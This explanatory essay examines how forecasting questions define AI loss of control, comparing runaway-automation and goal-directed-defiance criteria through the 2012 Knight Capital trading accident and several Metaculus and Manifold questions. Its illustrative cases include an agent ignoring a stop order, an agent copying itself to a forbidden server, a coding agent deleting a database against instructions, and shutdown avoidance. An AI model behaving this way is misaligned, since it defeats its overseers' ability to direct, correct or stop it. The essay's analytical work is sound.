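# Runaway automation or goal-directed defiance: what should count as AI loss of control in forecasting questions

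## The two criteria and how a forecasting question uses them

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people cannot direct, correct or stop an automated system when they need to. Legislators have begun to write the phrase into law, AI companies discuss loss of control in their safety documents, and forecasters estimate its probability, but they do not all mean the same event. Some apply the phrase to any automated system that does serious damage before its operators can stop it, whatever went wrong inside the system. Others reserve it for a system that acts against its instructions in pursuit of a goal.

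Two forecasters who agree about what is likely to happen can still give different probabilities for "AI loss of control by 2035" if they use different criteria. Suppose, for illustration, that both see a 30% chance that an automated system will do a billion dollars of damage by 2035 before its operators can stop it, and a 5% chance that a system will work against its orders to pursue a goal. The forecaster who applies the runaway automation criterion will answer 30%, and the one who applies the goal-directed defiance criterion will answer 5%.

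Real definitions cause the same confusion. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning of loss of control. They give the example of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, which wiped a company's production database after a user had told it to change nothing. The incident counts as loss of control under the European Union's wording but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because people regained control easily. Forecasters using these different definitions could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

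### Questions, criteria and judges

A forecasting question asks whether or when an event will happen. Forecasters answer with probabilities. Once the outcome is clear, someone settles, or "resolves", the question, and the forecasters receive their scores. The written rules for settling it are the resolution criteria. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless taxi company. Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart, so the criteria have to specify which one counts.

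Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, at least one of them may get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also suffers, because Metaculus publishes a median of its users' probabilities, with more weight on recent ones. An unweighted median of the two forecasters above would be 17.5%, which is not what either of them believes under either interpretation.

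Who applies the criteria depends on the platform. On Metaculus, only staff administrators may do so, and under the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, questions that need more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time are rejected unless they are important enough. For a small number of very important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a person or panel with authority to decide. On Manifold, a prediction market site, the person who creates a market decides how it resolves, as James, one of the founders, explained at its launch in *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*. Manifold's moderators may overturn a blatantly wrong resolution, but their rules let the creator's reading stand if it is defensible, "even if poorly". *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Manifold market on a billion-dollar AI accident in which the creator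 also judges whether the AI was "sufficiently advanced" to count.

None of these judges can summon witnesses or demand a company's records, so they rely on public evidence. A clause that nobody can check against that evidence will not work as intended, even if its meaning is clear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved NO because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

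Questions are especially hard to resolve when they concern events that would get little press coverage. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) found that among the hardest were those where the judge must verify that such an event did not happen. Careful checking by a human expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, and those questions were mostly about matters such as court filings and bond yields. The press will report the same day on an AI system that brings down a payment network, but if a system disobeys an engineer in a laboratory and the engineer switches it off, the only record may be an internal log.

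When a judge cannot decide how a question should resolve, Metaculus can mark it Ambiguous or Annulled, and a question about loss of control could need either. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because a company will not release its logs. It is Annulled when the question itself is unclear even though the facts are clear, for instance if everyone can read the logs but they still disagree about whether what they see there is a "goal". Bosse and colleagues put the share of Metaculus questions that end in annulment at about 8%.

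### Two tests a judge could run

The runaway criterion covers a system whose unintended operation its operators could not halt in time to prevent a stated harm, whatever the cause. A judge applying it has three things to find out:

1. Was the behaviour unintended, in the sense that the people running the system wanted it to do something else?
2. Did the operators try to stop it?
3. Did the harm named in the question come before they succeeded?

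The question resolves YES if all three conditions are met, whether the cause was a typing error in a settings file, a worn sensor or an AI system pursuing its own goals. The question writer has to specify a level of harm, in deaths or money, because otherwise minor faults such as a printer jam would count. The second condition excludes damage that nobody noticed until it was over, since nobody tried to stop it. A question writer who wants to include such cases has to say so in the question. The outcome then depends on whether the harm reaches the specified level within the time to halt, meaning the time from the start of the unwanted behaviour to its end.

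The defiance criterion covers only a system that acts against instructions or limits in pursuit of a goal. Here the judge must establish other facts:

1. Was there an instruction or limit in force?
2. Did the system act against it?
3. Did it do so for a goal, roughly an outcome toward which it keeps adjusting its actions?

This list sets no harm threshold, and the speed of the operators' response does not affect the result. The third condition excludes accidents. A delivery robot that crosses a forbidden line because its camera has failed has broken a limit, but not in pursuit of a goal. Misalignment, meaning that a system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended, is also not enough by itself. An AI system that games a test to get a high score is misaligned in this sense, but it defied no instruction if no one had forbidden the trick.

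Neither criterion contains the other, as a few cases show. All but Knight Capital are imaginary.

| | Operators could not halt it before the stated harm | Operators halted it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **It acted against an instruction or limit for a goal** | *Meets both criteria.* An agent moving hospital records ignores an order to stop because it has not finished, and destroys the records before staff can cut its access. | *Meets the defiance criterion only.* An agent copies itself to a forbidden server so that it can go on working. Engineers notice and shut it down within a minute. |
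| **It did not** | *Meets the runaway criterion only.* A faulty trading program floods the market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes while staff hunt for the cause, as at the firm Knight Capital in 2012. | *Meets neither.* A chatbot starts printing nonsense and its operator restarts it. |

The coding agent that wiped the database does not fit clearly into any of the four categories. It acted against an instruction, but a judge would still have to decide whether it did so in pursuit of a goal or had just lost track of what the user said. The runaway criterion would require that the user was trying to stop the deletion while it ran, and even then the loss of one company's database might fall below the threshold of harm.

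A question's author can also use a combined criterion, which counts an event that meets either of the two. Its probability is the sum of the two separate probabilities minus the probability of an event that meets both, because the sum counts that event twice. If, for simplicity, we assume that at most one relevant event occurs before 2035, and the forecasters above give a 2% probability to an event that meets both criteria, then their combined probability is 30 + 5 − 2 = 33%.

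A question that requires either criterion is easy to confuse with one that requires both. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, describes loss of control in its *Q&A* (2026) as models departing from authorised constraints so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. That description requires both a departure from limits and a failure to halt. It is close to the top left box of the table, to which our forecasters assign only 2%. Their views have stayed the same, but they have now given four answers to what sounded like one question.

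With the combined criterion, readers cannot tell from a YES which kind of event took place. The title is also hard to write. In its approval checklist, Metaculus warns against headlines that make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria do, and "Will an AI escape human control?" would be a very strong headline for a question that a botched software update could settle. Adding the word "malfunction" would not help much, because most readers take it to mean a breakdown, while Stix and colleagues also use it for misalignment and call cases without misalignment "pure malfunction".

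### The case for each

The runaway criterion focuses on harm. People who depend on a power grid need to know whether its operators can stop the control software when it goes wrong, and a blackout harms them just as much if the software didn't intend it. The judge can rely on times, losses and the operators' own account of what they did, which tend to come out after a large accident, and doesn't have to infer a machine's motives. The criterion also fits how engineers already use the phrase "loss of control", since they use it without reference to intent. Stix and colleagues note that in aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry to a chain reaction that ends in an explosion.

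There is also reason to think that harm without defiance will be common. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 70%. Both groups most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The forecasts did not depend on whether anyone had tried to halt the AI, so they are not probabilities of loss of control under the runaway criterion. Still, a bad infrastructure error could easily meet that criterion without any AI disobeying an instruction. Stix and colleagues also argue that pure malfunctions would continue even if researchers solved misalignment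 completely, because nobody can show in advance that a complicated system has no unknown faults.

But pure malfunctions, as they also say, are not unique to AI. In 2021 someone drafting a question about AI disasters asked for advice on the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*. The draft had a threshold of 100 deaths or a billion dollars. The first reply brought up MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which was blamed for more than 100 deaths. How much AI would a system like that need to contain before the question resolved YES? MCAS meets the runaway criterion with no AI in it, because the pilots did not intend what it did and tried but failed to stop it. But the person drafting the question wanted events that would support the idea that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is a serious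 problem, and a crash like this provides very little evidence for that.

The defiance criterion is useful here because it captures something that collapsing bridges and failing autopilots don't do, which is work around an order because it is in their way. Stix and colleagues say that other safety-critical industries have not yet had to deal with an agent that itself drives the loss of control. If a current system resists correction, that is evidence about whether more capable systems will, even if the incident lasted ten seconds and did no damage. It may be better not to wait for damage. A commenter in the LessWrong thread thought that by the time a deceptive AI causes a billion dollars of harm, it will be "rather too late to learn our lesson".

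There is some evidence that defiance would change people's minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of argument in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the median worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%. The organisers then looked for questions with high value of information, meaning those whose answers were expected to shift a forecaster's belief about existential risk the most. The sceptics' highest-ranked questions included ones about demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, in which an AI system acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task permits. The sceptics had little patience with theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. This evidence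 is limited, because the group was small and one of the best questions, on whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown, was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The main difficulty with the defiance criterion is the word "goal". Metaculus asks authors to apply the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, to their questions. A question passes if a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitely whether its criteria had been met. Metaculus includes "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among its examples of questions that do not easily pass. A clairvoyant who saw everything the AI did would still need to ask what the author meant by "goal".

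Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several narrow ones that a judge can check. For defiance, these might ask whether a developer will report that a model disabled its own shutdown command, or whether an outside evaluator will publish logs of a model using a password that its instructions forbade. But a model could do either by mistake, so these questions no longer test whether it was pursuing a goal. The other approach is to keep the term that is hard to define and appoint people to interpret it. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, relies on a "resolution council" for many of its entries. This allows the question to be resolved, but forecasters must then predict how the council will rule as well as what the model will do.

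## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading program that ran for 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began making trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm took 45 minutes to stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated for more than a year. Most of what the public knows about the accident comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

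### How the fault arose

The program was an order router called SMARS. When a customer wanted to buy, say, 1,000 shares, SMARS received this "parent" order, split it into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

SMARS contained an old function named Power Peg. When Knight used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the total reached what the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence to use it for something else, which disconnected Power Peg from the counter. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, and the fault did no harm for seven years because nobody used the function.

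In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for handling small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. They also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On a server with the new code, a "yes" would put the order into the new scheme, but on a server with the old code it would start Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician left one out. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

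Knight's systems produced a warning an hour and a half before the market opened on 1 August. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of these messages, which also mentioned SMARS. Knight had not designed them as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them that morning.

### Forty-five minutes

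When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid succession for every flagged parent order, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code, but they led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. The SEC (2013) wrote in its press release that the router had sent more than 4 million *orders*, and others have repeated that figure. In its formal order, the SEC used the 4 million figure for executions and gave the number of orders the router sent only as "millions". The two counts can differ because an exchange may fill one order in several trades or not at all, so the 4 million should refer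 to executions.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reported that the firm first estimated its loss at $440 million the next day. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million and fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Pfeifer, 2013) recounted that by then the loss had brought the firm close to bankruptcy and a competitor, Getco, had acquired it.

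People noticed the problem early. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced) reports that the head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Senior staff at Knight could see large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. The screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and some of what it showed was wrong.

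Knight's technology team searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural thing to try, since the trouble had started the day that code went into use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well once the new code was gone.

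Silver-Greenberg and colleagues also reported an analysis of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning. Volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The gap was widest at 9:58, when volume was six times greater, and by 10:15 trading was nearly back to normal. The SEC did not say when the team removed the new code, so we can't tell whether removing it caused the peak.

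### What "could not halt in time" means

The runaway criterion has three conditions. Knight clearly meets the first, since nobody at the firm wanted these trades. I think it also meets the second, that the operators tried to stop the system, though this is a little less clear. The SEC describes staff trying to repair SMARS while it ran, and the point of the repair was to end the unwanted orders. A strict judge could still argue that a repair is not an attempt to halt the system.

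The third condition is that the stated harm occurred before the operators stopped the system. Whether Knight meets it depends on the question's harm threshold. If a system does harm at a steady rate *r* and the threshold is *H*, the operators have *H*/*r* minutes to stop it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, its staff would have had roughly ten minutes under a $100 million threshold and more than an hour and a half under a $1 billion threshold. They took 45 minutes, so Knight meets the condition only at the lower threshold.

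When SMARS stopped, Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and its final loss depended on what it could get for them. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to take the shares at a discount. If a question requires the harm to occur before the halt, someone could argue that part of the $460 million loss came too late to count. Asking about harm that *results from* what the system did before the halt would be safer.

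The hardest words in the criterion are "could not", because it was physically possible to stop SMARS. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, which suggests that they were able to disconnect it. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. Other traders were baffled, and one expert told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch.

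Knight had some reason to hesitate. It was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Cendrowski (2012) explained in *Why Knight won't be the only one* that market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. Other high-speed traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble. Knight's staff had to recognise that they were facing a major error and then work out which system was causing it.

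Knight's staff had a way to stop the losses but didn't know what to switch off, though that morning's emails could have shown them where to look. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how AI developers should respond to incidents, cites Knight to show how quickly losses can mount. It also considers a different kind of case, in which an AI model copies itself to other people's computers and its developer would probably have no control over the copies. The engineers might then understand the problem perfectly and still have nothing to switch off.

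There is a good argument for counting both, because a switch doesn't help if the people in the room don't know they should use it, and when a system loses $10 million a minute, finding the cause is part of stopping it. But the criterion would then admit any expensive outage in which engineers took too long to find a bug. Such cases may also reflect the firm's practices more than the limits of human control. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, so a question that excludes events caused by people failing to supervise or test the system (a negligence exclusion) would probably leave Knight out.

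Question writers can avoid the dispute by replacing "could not". They can include cases like Knight by asking whether the operators *did not* stop the system within a given number of minutes of noticing the problem, which a judge can settle with a timeline. They can exclude such cases by requiring that the operators had no shutdown mechanism, or that they used one and it failed. A judge would then need to know how the system was built, which companies publish less often.

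### The Flash Crash: a halt without a diagnosis

People can sometimes stop a runaway process without knowing its cause. On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, US share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered most of that drop. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted a summary of the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and were soon trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile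 Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices steadied and then rose.

In the flash crash, no single operator had lost control of a single system. The fund's algorithm followed its settings and went on selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the event, reports that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the three previous days. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed how much the fund had contributed, because the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. A judge applying the runaway criterion would look for an operator's attempts to stop the system, but would not know which operator to examine. The five-second pause didn't require anyone to identify that operator. Some individual shares kept falling after it, and exchanges later cancelled more than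 20,000 trades at absurd prices. But Knight had no comparable brake on SMARS, such as an automatic block on new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a limit.

### Did the router have a goal?

The first two conditions of the defiance criterion are that an instruction or limit was in force and that the system acted against it. A literal-minded judge could find that Knight meets both, because each of the 212 customer orders was an instruction to trade a certain number of shares, and SMARS traded far more. Only the third condition, that the system did this in pursuit of a goal, clearly excludes Knight.

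A former bank technologist guessed a few days after the accident, before anyone outside the firm knew the cause, that the program had failed to register its completed trades and so kept running when it should have stopped. WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* reported that he compared it to the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which enchanted brooms keep fetching water until the room floods. He was roughly right about the fault, but that leaves open whether a program is pursuing a goal when it keeps sending orders because the counter that should stop it is broken.

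When it worked properly, Power Peg did something a little like that. It compared the number of shares traded with the number the customer wanted, and acted until the two matched, much as a thermostat runs the heating until a room is warm. The EU's markets regulator also describes such programs in terms of goals. It defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. If this is enough to count as a goal, every trading algorithm has one, and the third condition excludes very little.

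The broken Power Peg had even less of a goal than the working one, because the number of shares already traded no longer affected what it did next. A program pursuing the goal of filling 212 orders would have stopped when they were full. Saying that its goal was to send orders for ever would be like saying that a jammed car horn has the goal of making noise. For a forecasting question, the idea of a goal is useful only if it helps to predict what a system will do when something gets in its way. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that SMARS would have looked for another route to the market if someone had disconnected it. The servers did not resist when staff removed the new code, although removing it made things worse. Knight therefore fails the defiance test, and a judge can be confident about this because investigators could trace the behaviour to a few lines of code.

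### Was it AI?

A question about AI loss of control also has to specify whether a program like SMARS counts as AI. The current legal definition in the European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. SMARS was machine-based, worked without a person approving each order, and produced decisions that affected the market. The definition does not require a system to learn while in use. It is less clear whether SMARS "inferred" how to generate its outputs.

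The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require an AI system to be able to infer. They exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, and even a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves. Power Peg counted shares and sent orders by fixed rules, so it falls outside the definition. SMARS as a whole probably does too, although the SEC did not describe in detail how SMARS chose between trading venues.

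The boundary is not very firm. The same guidelines include expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, and list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the Commission's draft for giving examples with no obvious underlying logic and for magnifying a contradiction in the Act about rules written by people. The guidelines are not binding, and they call for each system to be assessed on its own characteristics. A question writer who borrows the EU definition unchanged will therefore leave the judge some hard cases.

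Suppose a firm today had the same accident with a router that used machine learning to choose between venues. The router would probably count as an AI system, although the cause would still be an old counter and a server that a technician missed. If a forecasting question required only that an AI system was involved, it would resolve YES for this firm and NO for Knight. Question writers can avoid this by requiring that the AI component itself contributed to the harm.

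### Knight as a precedent

Writers on AI risk often cite Knight, which is reasonable if they make clear what they are using it to show. If it counts as AI loss of control, the first such event happened no later than 2012, and a forecasting question about 2035 is about how often these accidents recur. Otherwise, Knight is still evidence about how people cope with fast automated systems, but not about whether an AI system would resist correction.

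*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats Knight as an ordinary software bug and contrasts it with failures in systems that learn. An image classifier built to tell dog breeds apart may label a cat as a dog even if its code has no bugs. Knight could therefore be an optimistic precedent, because its engineers had a specific fault to find and still took 45 minutes, whereas a learned model may have no faulty line of code.

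A probability of failure is harder to estimate from this case. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) models the loss as the probability of a failure, times 0.9 for the high level of automation, times an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million. Setting this product equal to the $440 million loss gives 440 / (0.9 × 500) ≈ 0.98, which the paper interprets as a 98% chance of failure per deployment. But the product is an *expected* loss, an average over many deployments, and $440 million is what Knight lost in a single failure. If each deployment had carried a 98% chance of such a loss, Knight would not have survived long enough to handle a tenth of US share trading.

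To estimate how many qualifying events to expect per year, a forecaster would need to count similar accidents, including small ones, across many firms and years. Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend drill to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight therefore had two accidents in less than a year that would meet a loss threshold of $5 million, but only the 2012 accident would meet a threshold of $100 million.

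*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws four lessons from Knight: check every server after an installation, delete dead code, sort alerts properly, and have an automated rollback, which returns a system to its previous version when something goes wrong. The first three would have helped. But a rollback is more or less what Knight's engineers did by hand when they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which restored the previous version containing Power Peg.

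## Forecasting questions that count AI malfunctions

Two Metaculus questions seem to cover accidents like Knight's. Both ask whether an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" will happen before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In mid-October 2025, the community forecasts were 80% for the first and 40% for the second. Metaculus displayed both forecasts beside an older question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023).

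The forecast for the $200 billion question had risen by October 2025. It was 25% in October 2024, when the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) cited it alongside its own estimates of catastrophic risk. It was still 25% when *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported it in 2025, with the $1 billion question already at 80%. That post subtracts the 25% from the 80% to get a 55% chance that the worst malfunction will fall between the two thresholds. The same subtraction with the October 2025 figures gives 40%. Forecasters had apparently come to think very large accidents were more likely, without raising their forecast for accidents of at least $1 billion.

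The death threshold rises tenfold between the two questions, but the dollar threshold rises two-hundredfold. A trading accident that kills nobody could conceivably reach $1 billion but would be very unlikely to reach $200 billion.

### The negligence exclusion

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* also summarises the rules behind the two titles. The event must "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly". It does not count if a person ordered the AI to cause the disaster, or if human negligence caused it, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly. The summary is a paraphrase, and the same post reverses the meaning of one clause of a Manifold market, so a judge would want to check the rules' exact wording.

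The exclusion has an understandable purpose. The 2021 draft on LessWrong was about an event "precipitated by AI" and didn't include the word "malfunction". In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, the commenter who had brought up Boeing's MCAS software worried that this wording covered two kinds of disaster that the question should distinguish. In one, people need a trustworthy AI and theirs unexpectedly turns out not to be. In the other, the AI performs reasonably well, but people use it in a way that causes a disaster.

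Suppose a hospital connects a chatbot to its drug dispensers, ignores the maker's warning that the chatbot confuses doses, and sends the pharmacists home. If patients die, we learn much more about the hospital's management than about AI. Without an exclusion for such cases, the question would increasingly measure how many organisations use AI carelessly.

However, the exclusion also removes most of the accidents that meet the runaway criterion, because the operators' delay in stopping the system is also evidence of poor supervision. Perhaps nobody was watching, or the people watching didn't understand what they saw, or they had no working off switch. A critic can call any of these negligence. Even if the harm came too fast for a human to react, the firm could have installed an automatic limit.

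In Knight's case, the SEC was deciding whether the firm had broken a rule requiring brokers to have safeguards, so it looked for missing safeguards and found plenty. An engineer could just as truthfully have blamed a disconnected counter. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists "AI failures" and "failures of human oversight" as separate mechanisms of unintentional harm. Knight fits both descriptions if its router counts as AI. A judge applying the exclusion would have to decide whether poor oversight caused the disaster or only allowed it to grow, and the word "negligence" doesn't settle that.

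The exclusion can also rule out cases of defiance. Suppose an agent copies itself to a forbidden server and drains its owner's accounts over a weekend when nobody is reading its logs. The agent has broken its limits in pursuit of a goal, but the owner has also failed to monitor it. A strict judge could therefore resolve the $1 billion Metaculus question NO, even though the 2021 draft was meant to capture this kind of evidence.

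Forecasters probably do not apply the exclusion this strictly. If qualifying accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*), where *n* is the number expected over the period. An 80% forecast then implies *n* ≈ 1.6 between October 2025 and the end of 2031. If a strict judge would exclude four in five accidents because of poor supervision, forecasters would have to expect about eight accidents of this size over that period, before any exclusions. Some may expect that many, but others may expect a lenient judge or may have read only the question's title.

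### "Operating as designed"

One Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, uses the phrase "loss of control" itself. Traders bet on whether such an incident will directly cause over $100 million of damage in 2026. In spring 2026 the price implied a 25% chance, up from 22% a little earlier. Only 26 people had traded by then, up from 23, so the price reflects the views of very few people.

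According to a note on the market, an AI wrote the description. Under the description's definition, loss of control occurs if an AI system operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". This is broader than a combined criterion. The runaway criterion requires that operators tried to stop the system, but this definition does not. The defiance criterion requires an instruction or limit, and a system can behave autonomously and harmfully without breaking one.

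Under its rules, however, the market resolves NO if human misuse caused the damage or if the AI "was operating as designed (even if harmful)".

Whether the router in Knight's accident operated "as designed" depends on whether the design is the code as written or what the designers intended. The router did what its code specified, since Knight's own programmers had disconnected the counter and the computer executed every line correctly. But nobody at Knight meant it to trade without limit.

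If the exclusion is read as covering any computer that follows its code as written, it cancels most of the definition, since computers nearly always do. The problem is worse for large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The computer does the arithmetic correctly even when the model deletes a company's database, so hardly any failure of such a model would count.

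The rules make more sense if "as designed" means "as the designers intended". On this reading, the exclusion overlaps with the words about what developers did not intend, but it still rules out some cases. Without the exclusion, an autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its makers wanted it to kill could count as a loss of control, because it "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". A judge who assumes that every clause has a purpose should therefore prefer this reading.

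The judge must still decide whose intention matters. The market's definition refers to developers, and Knight both developed and ran its router. But a trading firm today might use a model from an AI company that never thought about share orders. The judge could probably say that the AI company intended its model to follow customers' instructions, but that would be an inference.

Other parts of the description suggest that the question should resolve NO for an accident like Knight's. They distinguish "true loss of control" from misuse, hallucinations and poor design, and installing new software without a check is arguably poor design. The background section even includes an incident that this distinction would exclude, a false chatbot answer that wiped $100 billion off a company's share value.

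At least one trader seems to have had something like the defiance criterion in mind. They found it hard to imagine a $100 million loss-of-control incident involving an AI that wasn't autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. Knight lost more than $400 million through a program that could not do that. Other traders may have been thinking of accidents like Knight's. If so, the 25% combines answers to different questions.

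A judge would also have trouble finding the evidence. One of the market's resolution sources is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. An entry can therefore establish that somebody blamed an AI system, but not whether the system was working as designed.

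A regulator can establish this, but the SEC took more than a year to publish its account of Knight, and the market requires public documentation of the incident by 31 December 2026. If the same thing happened in August 2026, the judge would know the size of the loss within days, but the cause might stay unknown until long after the market closed.

### A market that counts poor supervision

The creator of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* treated negligence in the opposite way from the Metaculus questions. A user asked about a case they thought would be ambiguous, in which people didn't check on the AI even though their contract said they should. The creator called it "a clear YES" because the incident would still come from the unintended actions of a sufficiently general AI. The market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would be enough,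 as would 50 deaths plus $500 million in losses.

In autumn 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 54% by the end of 2028 and 71% by the end of 2030. By the same formula as before, 71% over about five years implies roughly 0.24 expected qualifying events per year. The 80% forecast on Metaculus implies about 0.26. Both rates amount to about one event every four years, although the Manifold market counts incidents involving poorly supervised AI and the Metaculus question excludes them.

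The comparison is rough, because the two sites have different users and the questions differ in other ways. Manifold's question requires a "sufficiently advanced" AI model, which lowers the rate, but it also counts some attacks that people start and an AI plans, which raises it. Still, if the negligence exclusion influenced forecasts much, the Metaculus number would probably be clearly lower.

The creator did exclude other kinds of human involvement. "A traditional software bug" does not count, and neither does a simple, narrow-purpose model such as a speech recogniser. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gets this clause backwards. One user suggested that the market might already have resolved YES if ChatGPT had written the bug behind the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed millions of computers. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a person had reviewed, edited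 and submitted the code. So the market can still resolve YES if a person failed to watch the AI, but it might not if a person checked the AI's work and missed the mistake.

The market also excludes zero-sum crashes from which prices soon recover, giving the 2010 Flash Crash as an example. Knight's loss was partly zero-sum too, since the traders on the other side of its bad trades gained from them, but the loss was not reversed and nearly destroyed the firm. The market's creator would have to decide whether a large transfer of money from one firm to others counts as "damage". The same dispute could arise over the phrase "economic damage" in the Metaculus questions.

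Some of the creator's examples have nothing to do with control. A building that an AI designed could collapse years after anyone last used the AI, when there is nothing left to switch off. This would resolve the market YES but would not meet the runaway criterion. None of the Metaculus or Manifold questions discussed so far requires that anyone tried to stop the system, so none is limited to runaway accidents.

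### Knight's accident under each wording

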